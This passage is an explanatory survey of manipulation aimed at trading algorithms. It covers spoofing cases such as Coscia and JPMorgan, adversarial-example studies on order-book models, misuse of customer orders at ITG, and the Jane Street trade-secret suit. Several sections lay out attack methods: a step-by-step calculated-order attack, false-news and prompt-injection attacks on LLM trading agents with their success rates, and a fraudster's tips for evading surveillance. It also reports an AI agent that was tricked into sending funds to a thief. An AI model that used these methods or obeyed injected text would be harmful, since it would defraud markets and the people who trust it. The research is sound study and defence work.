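The spoofer's main risk is that somebody sells to the false bid. Exchanges generally fill orders at the same price in the order they arrived, so the earlier, genuine bid for 100 shares gives some protection. But if a large seller arrives, the spoofer ends up with 900 unwanted shares, probably while the price is falling. A five-cent drop would cost the spoofer $45. With these figures, spoofing is profitable on average if this happens less than about 18% of the time.

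A spoofer can mislead a trading algorithm without knowing its formula. *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* (2016), a guide by the law firm Milbank, explains that some algorithms buy when buy orders outnumber sell orders, and sell when the reverse is true. With access to the program, a spoofer could work out how far a false order would move its estimate, but anyone can guess the direction. The same guess would probably work on a machine-learning model trained on past order books, because a real surplus of buyers often does come before a price rise.

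### The program that Michael Coscia commissioned

In 2011 the commodities trader Michael Coscia had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. They traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Judge Ripple (2017), in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal court's opinion, describes one round of trading in copper:

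1. Coscia's program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, which was above the market price.
2. It placed large bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, as if buyers were crowding in. The five contracts sold.
3. It bid for five contracts at $3.2750.
4. It offered 184 contracts at $3.2770 and then $3.2765, as if sellers were rushing to get out. Somebody sold it five contracts at $3.2750, and it cancelled the large offers.

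All this took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a difference of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts comes to $62.50. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

The programs cancelled the large orders as soon as any of them began to trade, once the small order had traded in full, or after a set time, usually some milliseconds. Park testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy", which Park took to mean that they should get a reaction from other algorithms. Coscia said he had seen on the screen that people traded more when one side of the market was larger than the other.

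On the Intercontinental Exchange, Coscia placed 24,814 large orders between August and October 2011 and traded on about 0.5% of them. He also placed 6,782 small orders, and about 52% of those traded. An economist called by the prosecution calculated that Coscia's average order was 1,592% of the size of his average trade, or about 16 times as large. For other traders, the figure ranged from 91% to 264%.

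Employees of three algorithmic trading firms described the firms' losses. Anand Twells of Citadel said his firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Hovannes Dermenchyan of Teza Technologies said his lost $10,000 in an hour, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets said his had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The first two figures are specific but cover very short periods, and the third is a guess. Because futures trading is anonymous, the firms could not have identified Coscia on their own, and investigators had to match the two sides' records. The court used Coscia's gain to estimate the total loss because adding up thousands of trades with unnamed partners was impractical.

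### The argument that everyone cancels

Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing measurable distinguished Coscia from the others. They also argued that the large orders were real, because anyone could trade against them while they were open, and other traders did so thousands of times.

The appeal court answered that the crime depends on what a trader intends when placing the order. An ordinary trader cancels because something, such as the price, has changed since then. Even a "fill-or-kill" order, which disappears if it can't trade at once, is meant to trade if it can. Coscia's programs, by contrast, kept the large orders from trading. The court also held that someone whose own conduct plainly breaks a law can't challenge it for being unclear about other people's conduct. It upheld the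 conviction and a three-year prison sentence.

The defence had a point about cancellation rates, since Coscia cancelled about 99.5% of his large orders on the Intercontinental Exchange and his lawyers put the rate for everyone else at 98%. The stronger evidence was that his large and small orders had such different outcomes. Evidence from the later trial of two JPMorgan traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, shows the same contrast.

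| Trader | Orders the trader wanted to trade | Orders meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% traded | 0.5% traded |
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Coscia's rows give shares of orders, and the other two give shares of contracts. The figures for Smith and Nowak come from episodes that prosecutors chose to illustrate spoofing. That selection exaggerates the contrast, though an expert witness testified that the pair's wider trading followed the same pattern. In all four rows, the share of false orders or contracts that traded was far below the 18% at which the imaginary spoofer would break even.

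Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

### JPMorgan's traders against "the algos"

JPMorgan's traders placed false orders by hand. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that traders in precious metals and US government debt had placed hundreds of thousands of them between 2008 and 2016 (*In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co*, 2020). It put the bank's gain at $172.0 million and other people's losses at $311.7 million. The losses were probably larger because a false order shifts the price for everyone who trades while it stands. The bank gained between about $200 and $900 per false order, and it agreed to pay $920 million. Wageningen University & Research's *JPMorgan and the spoof of July 20th, 2009* examines one larger episode, in which six false orders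 of 300 contracts each, placed and cancelled within 8.7 seconds, earned the bank an extra $3,743.50 on a sale of 100 contracts.

The regulator's timings are good evidence that programs were among the victims. On 10 December 2013, a trader offered 20 silver contracts for sale, with only five visible, and a few seconds later placed a false bid for 100. The 20 contracts began to sell one millisecond after the false bid arrived. In September 2011, a false offer of 3,000 Treasury note contracts led someone to sell to the trader's real bid within 36 milliseconds. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, so whoever responded was almost certainly using a program. However, the regulator chose these examples, and in another, from 2015, the reaction took about a second, which is slow enough for a person.

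The traders themselves also described algorithms as their targets. Christian Trunz, who had learned to spoof from Smith, pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. He called the contest with computerised rivals "man versus machine" and said the false orders were meant to provoke a reaction from the algorithms (Spence 2022, *Former JPMorgan trader reveals how his mentor taught him*). Another former trader, Christopher Jordan, told the FBI that the purpose was "to mislead the market, to outperform the algorithms" and to get good prices for a boss (Judge Kirsch 2025, *United States v. Gregg Smith*). According to prosecutors, a trader wrote in a 2012 message of "a little razzle-dazzle to juke the algos" (news report copied by the blogger aivarslode, 2020).

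Some of this spoofing had purposes other than getting a better price on the bank's own trades. In 2008, Smith sold 100,000 ounces of silver for a hedge fund and then placed a burst of false sell orders, and the price fell. The bank's salesman congratulated the client on selling in time. Asked why Smith had done it, Trunz said it made both Smith and the client look good, and that "everybody has an ego". The regulator also found that traders sometimes spoofed to protect options whose value depended on whether a price reached a certain level.

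Smith's lawyer said that rapid orders on both sides of the market were a way of competing with the algorithms, and that even a few seconds was a long time for an order to stay open in that market, according to The Wealth Advisor. On appeal, Smith and Nowak argued that they had intended to cancel the large orders only if the small ones traded, and that a conditional intention isn't spoofing. Kirsch replied that waiting for the small order to trade is the whole point of spoofing. The jury had in any case heard that only an unconditional intention to cancel would count, and had convicted both men, although it acquitted them of conspiracy. In August 2025 the court upheld their convictions and Jordan's.

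The three also argued that spoofing isn't fraud, because the other side gets the contract it agreed to buy at the agreed price. The court rejected this too, reasoning that placing an order on the Chicago exchange signals a genuine wish to trade, so a false order contains an implied lie. But in the Ethereum brothers' case, the judge found no such promise in a queue that had no terms of use. Whether it is fraud to mislead an algorithm with false orders therefore depends partly on what the market's rules lead other traders to assume about an order.

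### Trading firms on both sides

Citadel also provided a witness in the 2020 trial of two Deutsche Bank traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, as did another algorithmic trading firm, Quantlab. Both men were convicted, and the same appeal court upheld their convictions in 2022. Trading firms have reason to cooperate because spoofers profit at their expense. The exchange where Smith traded began to investigate only after another trader complained.

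Algorithmic trading firms have also been defendants. In 2019 one large firm, Tower Research Capital, agreed to pay about $67 million over false orders placed by some of its traders. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of using an automated system to manipulate futures on the S&P 500, the main US share index. He later pleaded guilty. A firm whose program cancels many orders only through careless design is not spoofing, since CFTC guidance, quoted by the court in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, requires a degree of intent beyond recklessness.

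### Recent cases and what the totals miss

The number of enforcement cases is a poor measure of how common spoofing is. The CFTC brought 58 new cases of all kinds in its 2024 financial year. It hasn't announced a total for 2025, but *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports a slowdown based on the agency's website. The agency merged nine specialised task forces into two and closed about half of its open matters. It still reached a $200,000 settlement with Flatiron Futures Traders and one of its traders, Brett Falloon, over spoofing in share-index futures. In May 2026 it fined Sidney Lebental $200,000 for about 50 instances of spoofing in Treasury futures, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Orders New York Trader To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2026). Lebental neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFTC's totals also leave out penalties that exchanges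 impose on their own members.

The stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has pursued individuals. In 2025 it settled with Ryan Cole, who allegedly made about $234,000 by spoofing little-traded options (SEC 2025), and with Artur Khachatryan, who allegedly made $373,885 over two years. Frank Cerisano allegedly made about $1.1 million in four years. According to the SEC (2026), one brokerage warned Cerisano and eventually closed the account, but Cerisano carried on through others.

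Mingran Wang, a California fund manager, pleaded guilty in June 2026. Wang spoofed more than 3,000 times between 2021 and 2024 and made about $1.3 million, or roughly $430 each time. Wang targeted more than 150 little-traded American Depositary Receipts, certificates through which Americans trade shares in foreign companies. A small false order can move the price of such a security because few other orders are waiting. On two days in January 2023, Wang accounted for all the trading in one of them. Wang was probably trading against a market maker's program, since hardly anyone else would have been quoting prices, but the published accounts don't identify the other side.

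Wang also tried to avoid the surveillance systems that look for spoofing. The false orders went through one brokerage and the real ones through another, so neither could see the whole pattern. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, notes on Wang's computer described hiding as the "most important thing" and included advice to randomise the pattern, switch between securities and spoof less often, even if that earned less. Like a phisher who blurs a logo, Wang was evading detection, though it is unknown whether any of the surveillance systems used machine learning. JPMorgan's traders had little need for such precautions before 2014, because the bank's surveillance couldn't effectively identify spoofing.

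Trunz testified that Smith had spoofed almost every day, and the bank's scheme ran for at least eight years before the settlement. Since a large, regulated bank could spoof for that long, a count of prosecutions must miss many cases, including those of any traders who avoided detection by following Wang's advice.

### Whose algorithms, and what kind

The trials established that the defendants meant to mislead other traders. The testimony of Park, Trunz and Jordan shows that they had trading programs in mind, but there is no sign that they targeted a particular one. The Norwegian traders knew from their trade confirmations that they were dealing with Timber Hill, but Smith could not have known whether a buyer was Citadel, Teza or a person trading manually. Spoofers are more like spammers, who don't know which filter will process a message and rely on most filters having learned similar things.

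It is harder to tell whether any victim used machine learning. The opinions in the Coscia and Smith cases say that the algorithms reacted to large orders, but not how they made decisions. The courts had no reason to ask, since spoofing is the same crime whether the victim relies on a neural network, a formula or human judgment. Some of the firms may well have fitted statistical models to past order books by 2011, but a program that used only the size-weighted price would have made the same mistake.

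A better model might not have helped either. Like the animated faces in the Chinese tax fraud, a false order is forged evidence that can mislead a person as easily as a program. A model could learn to discount bids that look likely to be cancelled, but a spoofer would then have to make false orders look more genuine, for example by leaving them in the market longer and accepting more risk that they would be filled. In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the only programs whose rules the court described in any detail were Coscia's own, and those rules were fixed.

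## Laboratory attacks on machine-learning trading models

A spoofer guesses which way a false order will push a trading program, but someone with a copy of the program's model could calculate which orders would mislead it most. Trading firms keep their models secret, so researchers had to build their own to test this. They published the first three studies in 2020 and 2021, and none describes an attack that made money.

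### Calculated orders in a real order book

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues used snapshots of the Nasdaq order book for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, taken every hundredth of a second. They reduced each snapshot to one number, the average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares in the orders at each price. Adding buy orders lowers this average, because they are priced below the sell orders, whereas it raises the size-weighted price that spoofers manipulate with false bids.

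Their models took one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. For each stock they trained a linear model (a weighted sum), a plain neural network and a recurrent network, which reads the numbers in order. The best models were right about 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even profitable price predictors usually beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

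The attacker in these tests could only add shares, in whole numbers, at the 20 prices in each snapshot. They could not change a price or remove anyone else's order. The researchers calculated the orders in four steps:

1. Take the real order book and calculate how the model's error would change if slightly more shares were waiting at each price in each snapshot.
2. Add shares where they would increase the error, and round the result to whole shares.
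3. Carry each added order forward into every later snapshot that includes its price. Once anybody trades at that price, treat the order as filled and take it out.
4. Recalculate the averages, feed them to the model and start again. Stop when the model gives a wrong answer, when the orders would cost more than $100,000 if they all traded, or after 200 rounds.

Write a for the attacker's orders, p(a) for the shares they add to each snapshot after the third step, x for the real order book, y for the right answer and S for the averaging. The attacker is trying to make

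L(f(S(x + p(a))), y)

as large as possible while the cost of filling every order in a stays below $100,000. The p is needed because a single order affects many inputs. Suppose the attacker offers 300 shares at $9.10 ten seconds into the minute and another 200 five seconds later. The model sees 300 extra shares for five seconds and 500 after that. If a trade takes place at $9.10 at the twenty-second mark, all 500 disappear. Had nobody traded there, the first order would have altered about 5,000 of the 6,000 averages.

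| Stock and model | Accuracy, untouched | With random orders | With calculated orders | Average value of calculated orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, plain network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent network | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, plain network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

The random orders were worth more than $2 million each time and did far less damage. The calculated orders used against Ford's plain network made up only 0.4% of the shares in the order book. If equal numbers of shares were waiting at every cent from $8.91 to $9.10, adding 0.4% more at $8.91 would lower the average price of $9.005 by about four-hundredths of a cent. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and it traded about a fifth as much, so a change of one whole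 share was often too coarse.

Goldblum and colleagues don't regard this attack as a real threat, because the attacker knew the model's weights and the right answer, and could see the end of the minute while choosing orders for the beginning. The researchers therefore used past data to calculate a single sequence of orders that would push a model towards a chosen prediction, and replayed it on later data and other models. A sequence calculated on the plain network for Ford, amounting to 0.8% of the order book, moved the recurrent network to the chosen prediction in 40% of the cases they counted.

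The test counted only inputs that the model got right before the attack and for which the attack's chosen answer was wrong. If the recurrent network was equally good at all three answers, those were about a quarter of all inputs, so the counted successes amount to about a tenth of all inputs. The test left out predictions that were already wrong, although a trading firm would act on those too.

### A small change to the price feed

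*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls a broker, or the connection between a broker and a customer, and alters the prices that the customer's program receives, without placing any orders.

Nehemya and colleagues trained three neural networks of different designs on data from late 2017 to predict, from 25 minutes of prices for a share in the S&P 500 index, whether it would rise or fall over the next five minutes. All three were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers then used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to calculate one small pattern of price changes that they could add to any 25-minute stretch to produce a prediction of a rise. The changes averaged between 0.02% and 0.03% of the share price, or less than 4 cents on a share costing $141.

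They tested the pattern on the next six weeks of data. Prices rose in half of the test cases, but with the pattern added, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The pattern was least effective in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply.

In tests on IBM and Apple shares, a pattern calculated for one network also worked on the other two about 94% of the time. Nehemya and colleagues present this as an attack on an unknown model, but all three networks used the same code to prepare the prices and were trained on the same data. The researchers suspect the shared code explains the result. A firm that wrote its own code might be much less exposed.

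The researchers also tried to defend the models by retraining them on altered data. This reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on genuine data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since guessing would give 50%, the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Comparing prices from several brokers would be a simpler defense, although it costs more and the feeds may differ slightly even without tampering.

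The attacker must first break into a broker or a customer's connection, and someone who can do that may have easier ways to steal. The advantage of calculating the changes to the price data is that they can be small enough to look like routine errors. The fastest trading firms would be hard to reach this way because they usually take prices directly from the exchange.

### A simulated market that reacts

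In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) built a small artificial market in which a program could respond to the false orders. Forty investors, about half buyers and half sellers, traded with one market maker. When the waiting buy orders were for more shares than the waiting sell orders, the market maker's program raised both its buying and selling prices.

The attacker didn't know this rule. It trained a simple model on the visible order book to predict the next price movement, then used the fast gradient sign method to calculate changes to the book. Many of these changes were impossible, because a trader cannot alter other people's prices or withdraw their orders. The attacker therefore ignored the calculated price changes and placed a one-unit order on either the buy or the sell side at each level, where between 4 and 19 units were typically waiting. It cancelled these orders and started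 again in the next round.

Miot ran a million rounds of trading with each set of participants. The market maker's median profit fell by 5% when another trader placed random orders, and by 8% when the attacker placed calculated ones. The attacker lost an average of about 50,000 in the simulation's currency, while the ordinary investors did better than before. Miot concludes that such attacks can harm other traders but that making them profitable would take more work.

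### What a live market would add

Goldblum and colleagues replayed recorded data, so the other traders in their tests did exactly what they had done without the false orders. In a real market some of them would react, perhaps by copying a false bid or selling to it, and this would change the numbers the attacker was trying to control. Of the three studies, only Miot's lets other traders respond, and there the calculated orders did only slightly better than random ones. This is weak evidence against the method, because Miot's attacker was crude, but it suggests that tests on replayed data overstate how well the attacks work.

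The attacker also risks having the orders filled. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an attack at less than $1, before fees, because prices rise about as often as they fall, but a single attempt can cost much more. For example, an attacker might place orders for about 2,700 Ford shares, worth $24,000, hoping to sell the victim 1,000 shares for a cent too much. If the attack works 40% of the time, the expected gain is $4. If all the false orders fill and the price then moves two cents the wrong way, the loss is about $53. The attacker would lose money overall if this happened more than about once in 13 attempts.

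Speed is another difficulty, because calculating a new attack can take up to 200 rounds of computation for one minute of data, and by then the order book has changed. The attacker has to use a prepared sequence of orders instead, which may take most of a minute to play out, whereas Coscia's spoofing programs finished each cycle in under a second. Nehemya and colleagues argue that, for this reason, attacks through the order book suit only thinly traded shares. Goldblum and colleagues had more success with heavily traded Ford than with Nvidia, but they tested their attacks on replayed data, where the attacker's orders arrive without delay.

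Real trading models are also secret. All of Goldblum and colleagues' models used the same average over the same minute, but a firm might use the full order book, the prices of related shares or a different time span. An attacker who guessed wrong might do no better than a spoofer with a rule of thumb.

Calculated orders may be harder to detect than ordinary spoofing because they can be very small. But an exchange could spot a fixed sequence that is used repeatedly, and it can trace orders to the accounts behind them. The US law on spoofing would apply whether a person or a program chose the order sizes, and the attacker's own code could be the best evidence of an intention to cancel, much as Coscia's was.

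### Trading agents that read the news

Since then, researchers have turned to agents built on language models, which read news and social media posts and then decide what to trade. Some brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites the broker Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026. An attacker can reach such an agent by publishing something it will read.

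Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested attacks on a trading agent built on OpenAI's inexpensive model GPT-4o-mini. The agent received market data and news about one of 15 US shares and chose to buy, sell or hold. False financial information changed its decision in 62% of runs. Text that told it to ignore its instructions, or otherwise tried to take control of it, changed its decision in only 14%. The agent's job was to act on news, so a false report didn't conflict with its instructions.

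Two reports worked on all 15 shares every time. One said that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The arrest story stopped working when the researchers removed its source or words such as "breaking", but they tried this on only one share. They counted any change of decision as a success. In a separate test with reports of specific events, 87% of the changes were in the intended direction.

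Using a more capable model gave only limited protection. GPT-5, by then more than a year old, changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every false report that the researchers had labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines. The arrangement of the agents mattered more. The attacks' success rate fell to 9% when three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which combined their views for the trader, but was 74% when the analysts debated each other instead.

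None of this required gradients or queries to the agent. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a calculated attack on these agents. Its software makes small edits to real news about Bitcoin, such as changing a figure or reversing a trend, and keeps those that stay close to the original and get past a misinformation detector. It also learns from the agent's reactions. A type of edit that has already changed h decisions gets a weight of 1 + αh in the next random draw, where α sets how strongly past success counts.

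This changed 26.67% of the agent's decisions, a lower rate than Wang and Saxena got from plain lies, though the two tests used different agents and markets. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident. An outsider could not normally do this. Giving the agent evidence from past prices to compare with the news made it more resistant.

Attackers can also hide their changes from people. Wang and Saxena describe an experiment in which Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered one day's headlines with look-alike characters and invisible text. This cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

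### From a changed decision to a profit

An attack that changes a trading model's decision often loses the victim no money. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a team of agents on Bitcoin and four large technology shares, using data from the first three months of 2026. When they replaced a tenth of the news articles with false ones, the team switched to the attacker's choice on about 20% of the days when it would have chosen something else. With 80% of the articles false, the rate was only about 31%. The median effect of a successful switch on a $100,000 portfolio was zero, and the average attempt with false news gained the victim $4.

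Sustained attacks had larger effects. In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), an agent that started with $5,000 and traded for a month earned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with coordinated false news, a difference of about $317. Another agent, which followed fixed stages, earned 5.83% with the false news and took much smaller risks. Both studies left out trading costs.

To profit from the victim's loss, the attacker has to buy or sell before the agents do and trade out afterwards. Wang and Saxena estimate that one false post could lead each agent with $20,000 to trade about $16,000 of shares, moving the price enough for the attacker to make roughly $10 per agent. They consider that estimate too high for large companies' shares. Even at $10 per agent, the attacker would need about 1,000 agents to read the same post and react in the same way to make $10,000. That is less than 1%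 of Robinhood's figure, but nobody has published how many of those agents follow the same share or read the same sources.

Large numbers of similar agents could also move a market by themselves. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three newer models a false headline, and all three sold their entire holding. The models did the same when given the text of a fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. Adding automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. How far this applies to real markets depends on these agents' share of trading.

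False news moved markets long before such agents existed. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

### The missing cases

Nobody has publicly documented a calculated attack on a trading model in real use. In 2021, Nehemya and colleagues knew of no attacks on the type of fast trading program they studied, and later researchers worked with historical data or simulations. In the closest real case, AIXBT, a supposed AI trading agent, transferred 55.5 ether to a thief in March 2025 after someone entered fraudulent prompts through its dashboard, according to an AI Incident Database entry cited by Na and colleagues. The thief got the agent to hand over the money directly, without calculating an attack or misleading it about prices.

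The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A firm could miss an attack, because buying at a slightly bad price is one small loss among many, and models lose accuracy anyway as markets change. An exchange can see which account placed an order but not how the account's owner chose the order's size. A firm that discovered an attack would have good reason to fix its model quietly, since a public complaint would tell competitors how the model worked. Wang and Saxena add that developers keep profitable trading agents private, so outsiders don't know what there is to attack. Even on Ethereum, where every payment is public, researchers found thefts from trading bots, very few of which had been reported.

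Spoofing investigations provide a little evidence that calculated attacks are rare. Investigators obtained spoofers' programs, messages and private notes, but none of the published accounts mentions an attempt to build a copy of someone else's model and calculate orders from it.

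## How rivals learn a trading firm's strategy

To design orders against another firm's model, a trader would first have to learn something about how that firm trades. Firms learn such things by studying market data, misusing customers' information and hiring one another's staff. A rival that finds out a fund is buying a certain share today can make money from that order, but could not trade the same way next month without knowing why the fund was buying.

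### Spotting a large order

A pension fund that buys $2 million of one company's shares all at once will usually use up the cheapest offers and pay more for the rest, so its broker's software splits the order into small pieces and places them over hours or days. Anyone who notices can buy alongside the fund and sell after the fund's remaining purchases have pushed the price up. Traders call this order anticipation, and it is generally legal for someone who uses only public data. A broker who does it with private knowledge of a customer's order is front-running, which is illegal.

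A split order is hard to spot at first. Suppose other traders make 900 trades an hour in a share, with buyers and sellers equally likely to start each one, and the fund adds 30 purchases an hour. After one hour, buyers have started about 480 of the 930 trades, 15 more than half. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about 15, so an observer could conclude nothing. After nine hours the excess is about 135, roughly three times the 46 that chance typically accounts for.

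If the fund makes k trades an hour among N others, the excess after h hours, as a multiple of the typical chance shift, is

k√h / √(N + k).

With these numbers it is about 1 after one hour and 3 after nine. If the fund traded half as fast, the pattern would take about four times as long to become equally clear, and the fund would have bought twice as many shares by then. Real markets are harder to read because other investors are splitting their orders too.

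The most detailed evidence comes from Sweden. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) combines the trading records of four large institutional investors with exchange data that named the member firms on both sides of each trade. The records cover 30 Swedish shares from January 2011 to March 2013. Van Kervel and Menkveld reconstructed 5,136 large orders, which on average were worth $2.2 million and took 156 trades and a little over four hours to complete. They then added up the trades that ten large high-frequency trading firms made while each order was in progress.

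At first these firms mostly traded against the funds. When a fund was buying, they sold about $20,000 more than they bought, as market makers would. But if the order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched sides and bought as well. After about 20 hours of trading, they had on average bought roughly $300,000 more than they had sold. They also switched sides when funds were selling, though the evidence for this was weaker. Seven hours is most of a trading day, so the firms' speed doesn't seem to have helped them recognise the orders sooner. Most orders finished within seven hours, and only about a sixth of the purchases and a tenth of the sales lasted long enough for the switch to show up clearly.

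To check whether fast traders and funds were simply reacting to the same market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld looked at similar periods in the same shares when none of the four investors was active. The fast traders traded against price movements then too, but in the comparison for purchases they didn't later switch sides. The switch therefore seems related to the funds' orders.

When the firms traded one standard deviation more heavily alongside a fund, the fund's costs were $4,480 higher, slightly more than the average cost of a whole order ($4,294). The firms' own gross profit was only $850 higher. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the firms caused the extra cost. The firms traded most heavily alongside the best-informed orders, and the prices of those shares would probably have moved anyway as the information spread.

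Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, had a better test of cause and effect because they could compare Canadian shares before and after a regulatory change that reduced high-frequency traders' order activity. After the change, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, making small trades more expensive, but large institutional trades moved prices less. This improvement was greatest for the best-informed institutions.

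Order anticipation explains only part of this effect. A market maker that has just sold shares to a fund may need to buy some back, and so competes with the fund without trying to predict its trades. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two-thirds of the competition to managing inventory in this way and one-third to deliberately trading on the fund's order. Those trading on the order predicted the fund's trades from past price movements and imbalances between buyers and sellers, which anyone with a market data feed can see.

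High-frequency traders don't anticipate orders in every market. In Canadian bond futures, they supplied small amounts of liquidity to institutions building large positions and showed no sign of anticipating even the largest and slowest orders. This may be because a fund is less likely to have private information about government bonds than about a single company, so its orders are less worth following.

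### Reading customers' orders at ITG

A broker can look up its customers' orders, so it doesn't need statistics to detect them. ITG, a New York brokerage, ran a dark pool called POSIT. Dark pools are private markets that don't display waiting orders, and investors use them to hide their intentions. ITG also advertised itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning it traded for its customers and not for itself.

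From April 2010 to July 2011, ITG secretly ran a trading desk of its own called Project Omega. The SEC (2015) describes its methods in an order whose facts ITG admitted. Until December 2010, the desk's programs received a live feed of orders that other brokerages had sent to ITG's algorithms, including the size of each order and how much of it remained. The SEC gives this example:

1. Omega sees that a customer wants to buy a share for which the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02.
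2. Omega buys the share at $10.00 on a public market.
3. ITG's algorithm sends the customer's order to the dark pool.
4. Omega sells the share to the customer there for $10.02 and keeps the two cents.

The team could predict the third step because most of its members had worked on ITG's algorithms. The team also made sure the dark pool's settings would let these customers' orders trade at the full offer price. A customer who traded at the midpoint would have paid $10.01, so the arrangement could cost the customer a cent a share.

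The desk also had a feed of customers' trades in other firms' dark pools. If a customer had just sold a share at the midpoint in one of them, Omega inferred that more buyers might be waiting there. It then bought a share at a lower price on a public market and tried to sell it to those buyers.

Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares and took in $2,081,304, or roughly a sixth of a cent per share. ITG regarded Omega as an experiment and limited its open positions to $500,000. ITG had to give up the revenue with interest and pay an $18 million penalty, then the SEC's largest against this type of trading venue. The total was nearly ten times Omega's revenue. ITG later paid another $12 million to settle separate SEC charges over its dark pool, without admitting or denying them.

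ITG's compliance department had told the desk in writing that it must not see customers' orders, but the executive in charge misled the department about how the strategies worked. That executive also remained responsible for the dark pool and ITG's algorithms. At least 140 employees, including at least three interns, had access to confidential information about the pool's customers.

Weak access controls don't prove misuse. In December 2025 the brokerage Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty over a database of customer information, without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*, the SEC alleged that employees, including those who traded for the firm itself, could open the database with two widely shared usernames and passwords, and that this created a risk they would misuse the data.

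### Traders who left Jane Street

Brokers can see a customer's orders, but a firm's own traders also know the reasons for them. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund group Millennium, along with Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, two traders who had left Jane Street for Millennium that February. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses them of taking a strategy the firm had researched since 2018. Jane Street had deliberately made expensive test trades to develop the strategy and used machine learning to refine its trading rules. Much of the public version of the complaint is blacked out, but a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion in 2023, according to Claims Journal (2024).

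Jane Street's evidence was circumstantial. Its profits from the strategy fell within days of Schadewald's arrival at Millennium, and a new participant in the market began placing orders "mirroring" its own. Schadewald replied that it was "impossible" for the pair to have cost Jane Street more than $150 million in two months, since they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). Jane Street could have lost more than Millennium gained, because when two firms compete to buy the same underpriced options, the price rises and much of what they lose goes to the sellers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that something else may also have reduced Jane Street's profits.

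The traders said they had relied on their experience, not secret algorithms. Millennium pointed out that Jane Street had made record profits in India after the traders left. Jane Street answered that if the strategy had been common knowledge, Millennium's other traders would already have been using it.

Judge Paul Engelmayer was sceptical at first and gave Jane Street a deadline to specify the secrets. BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute* reports that the firm was temporarily allowed to show them only to the court and outside lawyers. Engelmayer later ordered it to share a more detailed account with its two former traders. He also dismissed the defendants' counterclaim that Jane Street had sued in bad faith. The two sides settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the strategy was a trade secret or whether anyone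 had stolen it.

Other firms have brought similar cases. Citadel Securities sued two former employees in 2023, alleging that they had used its confidential strategies while founding a cryptocurrency trading business. The brokerage BTIG accused a rival, StoneX, of stealing its automated trading code.

### Altered models at Two Sigma

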